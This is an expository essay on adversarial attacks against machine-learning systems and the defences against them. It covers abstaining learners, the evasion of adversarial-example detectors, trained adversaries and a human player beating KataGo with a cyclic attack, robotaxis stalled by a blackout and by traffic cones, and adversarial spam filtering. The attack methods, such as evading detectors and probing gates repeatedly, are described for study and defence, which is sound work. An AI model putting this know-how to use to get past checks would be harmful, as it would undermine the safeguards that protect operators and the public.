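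Neural networks with millions of adjustable weights typically have VC dimensions in the millions or higher. At d = 1,000,000, the formula gives a requirement of about 6.7 billion labelled examples to bring ε down to 10%. Noise in the labels also limits the guarantee, however much data is available. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals will both be below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

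The theorem does not limit how many altered or novel inputs the learner refuses. It can't, because an input unlike anything in training may have no predictable label. The till in the first section could refuse every dragon fruit indefinitely and still satisfy the theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data under-represent some group of people, because members of that group would face most of the refusals. They recommend collecting better data, or not using machine learning at all.

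The theorem gives some protection against sabotage because it limits the unaltered honest inputs that an attacker can get refused to a share ε of the batch. But the attacker can still submit 10,000 strange inputs and leave reviewers with 10,000 refusals to check. On the fallback test, the guarantee assumes that these refusals do no harm, but they do if reviewers are scarce or if stopping is itself dangerous, as on a road.

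### Later theory

Rejectron also relies on a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and for some very simple classes this is computationally intractable. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner accept or reject the whole test batch. The learner must accept if the test and training distributions are the same, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. One of their methods compares averages, spreads and similar statistics of the training and test data and rejects the batch if they differ. This gave efficient algorithms for *halfspaces*, rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary, when the training data follow a bell curve. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the approach to broad classes of regression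 problems, again without assumptions about the test data.

Rejecting whole batches of test data works poorly when an adversary contributes to them. The learner is required to accept a batch only if the test and training distributions match, so an adversary who adds enough unusual inputs could cause everyone's inputs to be refused. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed how to turn any efficient learner that rejects whole batches into one that refuses individual inputs, provided the original learner works for every training distribution. When the original learner rejects a batch, it has distinguished test data from training data, which yields a weak test for single inputs. Their method combines many of these tests to divide the inputs into regions and refuses inputs in the regions that contain mostly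 test data.

The equivalence also means that hardness results for refusing single inputs apply to whole batches. If standard beliefs about what computers can learn efficiently are correct, both tasks are hard even for halfspaces when nothing is assumed about the training distribution. They are no longer hard for halfspaces if the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives another method for refusing single inputs, which fits a polynomial to the training data and then filters the test data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a method related to Rejectron for systems that act step by step.

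A till or a payment system has to decide on each input as it arrives. In the theory of this setting, an attacker may insert any number of inputs into a stream of T, and the learner sees the correct label after each decision. Every mistake counts against the learner, but a refusal counts only if the input was honest. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows the distribution of honest inputs. The algorithm makes at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and refuses at most two honest inputs on average. For intervals and a stream of a million inputs, the limit is 96 mistakes, even against an adaptive attacker.

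Without that knowledge the learner does much worse. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some class with a VC dimension of just 1, the total number of mistakes and refusals on honest inputs must grow at least in proportion to √T. The attacker in the proof divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own population of inputs. One block is honest and the attacker injects the rest, but the learner can't tell which one is honest. If it abstains freely, it also abstains through the honest block, and if it answers, it risks missing a rare positive in every block.

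Blanchard and colleagues found an algorithm that matches this limit, at about √(dT), when the attacker fixes the inputs in advance. Against adaptive attackers, they have comparable results only for more structured classes, and for linear classifiers part of the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of features. An operator with a trustworthy record of honest traffic therefore has a large advantage over one who must learn from a stream that already contains attackers' inputs. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that even then, the number of wrong refusals remains unknown, because nobody reveals which inputs were honest.

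### Gates that judge one input at a time

In practice, engineers build simpler gates. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the usual design, which scores how familiar each input looks and abstains when the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. This design doesn't stop an attacker from looking for inputs that score as familiar.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported. When they adapted the attack to each detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

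One of the ten is close to a pure familiarity gate. It compares a network's internal representation of an image with its representations of training images that have the same label. Confinement fails directly here, because on CIFAR-10 the gate scored the attacked image as *more* familiar than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to fool it.

The detector that best resisted attack ran the network about 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 and still caught 60% of the images from the first attack adapted to it. A second attack, redesigned to account for the randomness, succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes to the images about five times larger than before, though people still could not see them.

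In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) explains why such detectors keep failing. Suppose a detector answers correctly on a clean image, and either answers correctly or refuses on any altered version within distance r. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never refuses and withstands alterations up to r/2. Given an altered image, the classifier searches within r/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. It always finds one, because the clean original is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the original, so the detector's answer on it is correct.

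A similar construction works in the other direction. Abstention therefore at most roughly doubles the distance a model can withstand, ignoring computing time. Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under alterations up to a distance of 2.9. If so, a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 should exist, but the best known classifier managed only 30% there. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied results far beyond the best classifiers, mostly because their designers had tested them only on fixed attacks.

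Tramèr grants that his theorem doesn't rule out sound detectors even if fast robust classifiers are out of reach, because the classifier in the proof is too slow to run. But he answers that a shortage of data, not computing power, seems to hold robust classifiers back. The prediction also fits defences whose performance has been proved. A certified classifier reached 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8.

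None of this contradicts Rejectron. Tramèr's detector checks each image separately and fails if a single nearby alteration gets through, whereas Rejectron processes the whole batch and is allowed a share ε of errors. Tramèr's argument also needs a measure of distance in which the combined size of two changes is at most the sum of their separate sizes, and the usual measure for a pasted patch lacks this property. His theorem therefore covers neither the thief with a sticker nor one who submits an entirely new object.

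If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unfamiliar inputs and each try is independent, the thief needs 100 tries on average to get one through. He has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 95% chance within about 300. If only half of the accepted inputs produce the answer he wants, the average rises to 200 tries.

The gate's 1% miss rate understates how often an attacker gets through once he has found an input that works. If he submits 1,000 different unfamiliar inputs, about ten get through. If he instead repeats the first one that works, which takes about 100 tries to find, about 900 of the 1,000 submissions get through. Lowering the miss rate to 0.1% raises the average search to 1,000 tries, but the stricter threshold usually refuses more honest inputs too. If the system receives 200,000 inputs a day, wrongly refusing another 1% of them gives reviewers 2,000 more cases daily.

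In practice, the tries are rarely independent. A thief who keeps making small changes to one failed input may fail every time, and hiding the gate's score or closing accounts early slows his search, as described in the first section. The operator can make the gate random, so that an input that passed once may fail the next time. But an attacker can look for inputs that pass almost every time, as the 98% success rate against the randomised detector shows.

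A batch method is also best at detecting repetition. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running theirs daily on images a system has already classified. Such a check, run nightly, would probably find 900 copies of one input, but the thief would keep what they stole that day.

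## Go programs: superhuman on average, beaten by a trained opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, plays far better than any human on average. The rules are fixed and an opponent can only place a stone or pass, so he can't do anything like altering pixels or holding up a strange object. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, called *self-play*, so every game it trained on had an opponent trying to win.

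Go gives defenders nearly ideal conditions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write that average performance and resistance to attack don't fundamentally conflict in Go, whereas adversarial training can lower an image classifier's average performance.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then looks ahead by following a likely line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It evaluates that position and starts again from the current position in the game. Each pass is a *visit*, and the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network of December 2023 was already superhuman at 64 visits.

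Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo's strongest network of 2022. They kept KataGo frozen. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal weights. Its training differed from self-play in three ways:

- It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.
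- When it looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network instead of assuming an opponent like itself.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, and then to more search, as it began to win.

The first weakness the adversary found was trivial. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to reach positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the adversary found the *cyclic attack*.

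Touching stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling the last empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which cannot escape, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

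The adversary, using 600 visits, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo improved slowly with more search. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The search rule helps to explain why. On KataGo's turn at position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

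V(c) + α P(c) √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the network's average estimate over all positions already examined after c, and P(c) is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and α sets how readily the search tries neglected moves. Both V and P come from the same network, so an error in the network also misdirects the search. Suppose KataGo has examined 100 positions that follow from ignoring the ring. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in 95 of them and 1% in the five just before the capture, the average is still 94%, so ignoring the ring looks like a good move. Examining more positions gradually corrects the average, but Tseng and colleagues observe that KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. An attacker can therefore set a trap in which the capture lies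 further ahead than the search reaches.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Anyone who used as much computing as KataGo's developers could train an equal program and win half the games, so an attack is only interesting if it takes much less. Wang and colleagues estimate that theirs took 14% of the computing that went into KataGo.

### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the co-authors, studied records of the adversary's games and then used the cyclic attack without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public Go server with its own settings. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have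 since used the attack against several more of the top programs.

A trained adversary found the attack using more than 2,000 GPU-days (days of computing on a single graphics processor), but a strong player can repeat it after studying some game records. The cash-machine trick in the first section spread the same way.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 with a form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries. The table gives the adversaries' win rates by the number of visits per move used by KataGo or the program replacing it. The last column compares the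 compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| Network attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – | 6% |
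| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of training | Fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Further training made the original adversary effective again, this time against the December 2023 network, which had trained on attack positions for a year. The study's introduction reports that the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92% using 8% as much computing as the defended network, but doesn't give a visit count. The table of detailed results lists a 65% win rate at 4,096 visits, using 13% as much computing.

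A second adversary, which started from an early version that had not yet discovered the ring, found a different weakness. It sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and a group that was effectively dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much weaker above 1,024, because the deciding sequence is short and a deeper search finds it.

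In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May the retrained ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0% at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the new network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine reproduced this attack by hand against the December network at 4,096 visits, on the third attempt.

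For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its strength in ordinary play. In every round, it soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

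They also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It started from the same early version as the gift attack and found a ring attack on its own. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and another new adversary won 91%. But the two won only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made a strong attack harder to find. The rounds had also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go, though it remained far above human level.

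The amount of compute needed for attack and defence gives defenders some hope. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo. Learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But the defender has to spend compute finding many attacks and can still be beaten by one it missed.

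The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo used a *convolutional network*, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a *vision transformer*, in which every layer can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. The retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. But Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat with a ring.

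### Why the ring works

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. The transformer's losses are evidence against this, as is a test on an 11-by-11 board, where distance should matter less. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer's estimate of White's chance of winning averaged 79.9%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

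With convolution apparently ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore certain positions. If neither side builds rings, a bad rule for judging them doesn't lead to lost games, so training doesn't correct it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates both explanations. It compares a small convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, the mixed design reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, so design matters to some extent. But both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still did badly. Rings are presumably scarce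 in human games too, which suggests that the gap comes from their rarity in the training data and that self-play is only one way of producing it. However, the recorded games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, and KataGo's history shows that resisting an old attack is weak evidence of resisting a new one.

KataGo remained vulnerable to ring attacks after training on many examples of rings, which rarity does not explain. The nine adversaries varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation more or less separately.

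### Rare positions, with and without an attacker

Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence that rarely comes up in self-play. The developers fixed this by adding positions from the opening to the training games. The transformer, trained without those positions, lost one of its games against professionals after misplaying the same opening.

Self-play appears to have produced too few examples of both the ring and the Flying Dagger, so by the cause test they are one problem. Adding the missing positions worked for the Flying Dagger but repeatedly failed for the ring. Human players use the Flying Dagger because it is a known opening, and they did not invent a new version each time KataGo improved, whereas the adversaries kept searching for whichever ring KataGo still misjudged.

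KataGo's performance in ordinary play did not show how vulnerable it was to a trained adversary. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary play almost never produced the losing position, but the adversary produced it in nearly every game. As the transformer and a comparable convolutional network grew stronger during training, they also became more vulnerable to the original adversary, at both 1 and 256 visits.

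A Go program also cannot safely abstain during a game, because passing gives the opponent a free move. Handing the decision to a person would work well, since Tseng and colleagues judge that even an amateur would find the right defence virtually every time. But the program would have to detect when to hand over, and a check based on its own estimated chance of winning would not trigger, because that estimate would be 99%.

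### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger series that KataGo began releasing that month. KataGo's *About This Run* announces two further strong networks in March and April 2026. KataGo ranks its networks by having them play each other, which measures ordinary strength but would not reveal a weakness that none of them exploits. The page's updates do not mention cyclic attacks. An April 2025 note in KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes Go neural networks in general as weaker with very large groups and in races to capture. A cyclic attack usually involves both.

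KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026 and had released a transformer network by August. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service that uses the network, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary analysis, and they may include better judgement of large groups. Testing whether the network resists rings requires training an adversary against it. Each defended network that Tseng and colleagues attacked in that way lost most of its games to at least one new adversary, at 512 visits or more.

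## Robotaxis: a blackout and a ring of traffic cones

Unlike a Go program, which cannot safely skip a move, a driverless taxi can stop and request help when its confidence is low. Its operator also limits it beforehand to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions that the driving system is designed and approved for, such as a mapped area, certain kinds of road and a range of weather. This is the most developed way of keeping an AI system within familiar conditions, because engineers write the limits down and a public authority approves them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves each company's domain and publishes a description of it. A company that wants to carry passengers without a driver must also send a map of the domain to the state's Public Utilities Commission.

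Operators can shrink the approved domain when their cars have trouble. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, temporarily stopped using freeways in May 2026 after its cars struggled in construction and flood zones, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxi Wanders Into Phoenix Police Manhunt Near Sky Harbor* (2026). Waymo's cars have also blocked city streets inside their approved domain, once because of a power cut and many times because people deliberately stopped them.

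### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time. In a filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account:

1. A car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.
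2. In some cases it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. It waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.
3. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty.
4. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them.
5. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and began parking its cars or calling them back.

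In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop.

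A single dark signal was therefore familiar to the cars, which had a rule for it, and Waymo says that requesting confirmation had worked well in smaller outages. The new condition was the number of cars requesting it at once. An operational design domain describes a car's surroundings, such as the mapped area and the types of road, but it doesn't limit how many cars will need help in the same hour.

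At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. A simple model shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. Suppose N cars share c assistants, each answer takes t minutes, and each car drives for a minutes between questions. Together the assistants give c/t answers a minute, so when all of them are busy, each car gets one answer every Nt/c minutes. It stands still for whatever part of that time it doesn't spend driving:

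w = Nt/c − a

If 70 assistants serve 800 cars and each answer takes one minute, each car gets an answer every 11.4 minutes. Cars that drive for ten minutes between questions stand for 1.4 minutes each time. If they drive for only five minutes, they stand for 6.4 minutes, and about 450 of the 800 are standing at any moment. Halving the driving time between questions therefore makes the wait more than four times as long. Only the number of assistants comes from Waymo, so the model illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the evening.

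Smith, a legal scholar, observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that stranded Waymos in the real jam were blocking other Waymos, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He also suggested that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Before the blackout, he had argued that a car has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

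The stopped cars held up emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and seven incidents involved blocked public transport. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

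Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved a car themselves, while the city had records of at least four. Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets. The city cautions that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

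Experts drew opposite lessons about human confirmation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over unaided and that less human interference would make them safer. He blamed a rule requiring them to keep a cellular connection. CBS News also reported that the cars lost contact with their base when cellular service failed, whereas Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests.

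Waymo's main change is closer to Riggs's position. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In the model above, halving the requests cuts the wait from 6.4 minutes to 1.4 without extra staff. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals so that it can respond sooner.

These changes address power cuts, but the next large disruption came during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock, and the mayor asked California for standards covering emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

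San Francisco now also keeps robotaxis out of the area around large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. This restriction suits events such as parades because the city knows in advance when and where they will happen. A power cut comes without warning, but it doesn't move to another district in response to Waymo closing one, as an adversary could.

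### Stopping a car on purpose

In July 2023 a San Francisco protest group, Safe Street Rebel, began disabling Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting a traffic cone on the hood. The protesters objected to being unwilling test subjects. They avoided bus routes and cars with passengers inside, according to a radio report published by Wyoming Public Media (2023). KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that neither company answered questions about why a cone stopped the cars.

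A cone on the hood is unusual, and engineers might reasonably treat it as a gap in the training data, but a car has good reason to obey an ordinary cone in the road. In May 2024, after two robbery suspects fled on foot into a Waymo depot, police closed its exit with a single cone and the robotaxis queued behind it, according to a witness cited in SFist's *Waymos Waylaid In Their Lot After Robbery Suspects Ram Into One* (2024). A year later, Santa Monica residents tired of the beeping from two charging lots used cones, parked cars and slow walking to keep Waymos out. Waymo called the police about half a dozen times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Monica residents go to war against Waymo* (2025).

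A person can stop a robotaxi as effectively as a cone can, because the car does not move when somebody is too close. People have taken advantage of this to taunt the cars or climb on them, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), sometimes with passengers inside. In 2024, two men held a car in place while they pressed the woman inside for her phone number, she told NBC Bay Area in *Customers raise complaints as Waymo robotaxis get vandalized*. Waymo called such incidents extremely rare. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described another attack as leaving the passenger helpless and in grave danger.

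The Denver case is the clearest example of repeated interference. Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026. By late November, police had a report of a man who stopped his car in front of Waymos, set cones around them and threw eggs at them, sometimes from his driver's seat. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* says the police report quotes a Waymo investigator who counted "approximately 30 recorded incidents". The man's Toyota belonged to a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease from, which led Jalopnik to suspect a commercial grudge, but nobody has established his motive.

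Thirty stops in about three months are few compared with the 1,593 long stops during the eleven hours of the blackout, and they would barely change the average rate across all of Waymo's trips. But the man didn't need to know machine learning or search for a rare error, and his method kept working on one car after another. On the measurement test, this is evidence for two problems, because the rate of stops in ordinary traffic doesn't measure how easily one person can cause them.

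Someone can also overload the service without touching a car. In October 2025 the software engineer Riley Walz revealed that he and about 50 others had ordered Waymos at the same moment, according to Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025). They had all summoned cars to one dead-end street, and Waymo responded by disabling rides until the next morning (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*).

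Each of those orders was an ordinary request for a ride, so a gate that checks requests one at a time would have passed them all. The prank resembles the blackout because both concentrated a normal kind of demand on something with limited capacity. Planning for simultaneous demand would help with both, which, by the remedy test, is evidence that they are the same problem.

### The fallback as the goal

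Stopping is usually the right choice when a robotaxi can't determine whether driving on is safe. Suppose that driving on carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an injury that costs $1 million, and that stopping costs $20 in delay. Driving on then costs $100 on average, so the car should stop. If this happens ten times a day, stopping costs the company $200 a day and avoids $1,000 in expected injury costs.

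This calculation still holds each time a saboteur places the cones, because stopping costs less than driving into them or towards him. The car is therefore right to stop. But the saboteur can make stops more frequent and choose when and where they happen, and a stop that costs $20 on an empty side street costs far more in front of an ambulance. The trouble a stop causes gives him a reason to cause another, whereas the number of stops from natural novelty doesn't depend on how much trouble they cause.

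The rule of standing still therefore causes both kinds of blockage, but it fails for different reasons. In the blackout, the cars were waiting because too few people were available to answer them. In Denver there was no shortage of staff, and a prompt answer from a remote assistant would not have removed the cones. Motor1 quotes the auto engineer Jeff Fong as saying that "these cars have no countermeasures" against a human who wants to do harm.

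The new alert doesn't help either, because it counts requests about dead signals. Waymo also can't solve the problem by restricting where its cars drive. It can keep them off a flooded road or a freeway under construction until conditions improve, but someone with traffic cones can go wherever the cars are.

### How much it matters

So far the direct result has mostly been obstruction, some of it trivial. Cleaning up after the Denver attacks cost Waymo about $2,000, or roughly $67 per attack. Jeff Hunley, a passenger in one of the cars, was more shocked than scared and felt safe, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

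A stopped robotaxi can still do serious harm when it holds up somebody else. Before the cone protests, San Francisco's fire chief had already logged 66 incidents with robotaxis in a little over a year, including blocked fire engines (Fortune, 2023). The ambulance delayed during the blackout is another example, although nobody caused that delay on purpose.

A human taxi driver boxed in by another car and a ring of cones can't simply drive away either, and may make matters worse by trying. One passenger caught in an attack on a Waymo said he had felt safer than he would have with a human driver, according to San Francisco Download (2026).

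But a human driver can get out and move a cone, and an attacker can't be sure what the driver will do next. Waymo's cars are much more predictable. Anyone can learn their rule about cones and people from a video and exploit it repeatedly, on any car in the fleet. Goodfellow thought these traits make an error useful to an attacker. Reports of individual incidents can't show whether people deliberately stop robotaxis more often than human-driven taxis.

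Legal enforcement is the most promising response because it makes attacks riskier for the attacker without changing how the car drives. Robotaxis carry cameras, which help police identify attackers. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco* (Wang, 2025) reports that after a crowd stalled three Waymos in the city in 2025, the transport policy expert Selika Josiah Talbott called for strict enforcement, at least at first, to send a message.

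Prosecutors have brought such cases, but their deterrent effect is unclear. In August 2025 they charged a San Francisco man with four counts of vandalism against Waymos, alleging that he had put a cone on one car's sensors and caved in the windshield of another with a passenger inside. He was already on release in another case involving damage to a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. In Arizona, a man arrested on felony charges in 2020 had faced misdemeanor charges for similar conduct a few months before, the Associated Press (2020) reported. If the allegations are true, earlier charges did not stop either man, but crime reports don't include the people who were deterred.

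After deliberate attacks, Waymo has mostly turned to the police. In Denver it cleaned the cars, authorised its investigators to report seven of the incidents and sought criminal charges. None of the coverage of that case describes a change in how the cars respond to cones. The district attorney's office at first declined to prosecute, on the grounds that there was no crime without damage. It later began collecting evidence of damage and said it would work with the city attorney to stop the attacks. In early December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still considering whether the man had committed a crime. They were looking for damage to the cars, although cones can hold a car in place without damaging it.

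## Payment-fraud and malware filters: opponents who adapt for money

Robotaxi operators have dealt with saboteurs for only a few years, but spam filters, antivirus products and card-fraud systems have spent more than twenty years facing opponents who earn money by beating them. These opponents often succeed, yet email providers and banks keep the filters running. If the argument against the familiar regime implied that any beatable system is useless, these filters would be counterexamples.

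### The cost game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides weigh gains and losses. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and far more when the filter blocks a genuine message. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but each change he makes to disguise it reduces that gain, since an advertisement full of irrelevant words sells less.

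Their filter uses *naive Bayes*, a method that gives each word a score. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in genuine mail, so typical spam words score above zero and innocent ones below. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The excess is the message's *gap*, and the spammer looks for the cheapest way to close it:

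Cheapest disguise = min Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (score reduction from each change) ≥ gap

He makes the changes only if they cost less than he gains by getting through.

Suppose a mailing earns a spammer $20 if it gets through, but it scores 6 points above the spam filter's threshold. Each innocent word he adds lowers the score by one point and costs him $2 in lost sales. He adds six words at a cost of $12 and keeps $8. The filter's owner then retrains it, and each innocent word now lowers the score by only half a point. The spammer could still get through by adding twelve words, but they would cost him $24, which is more than the mailing earns.

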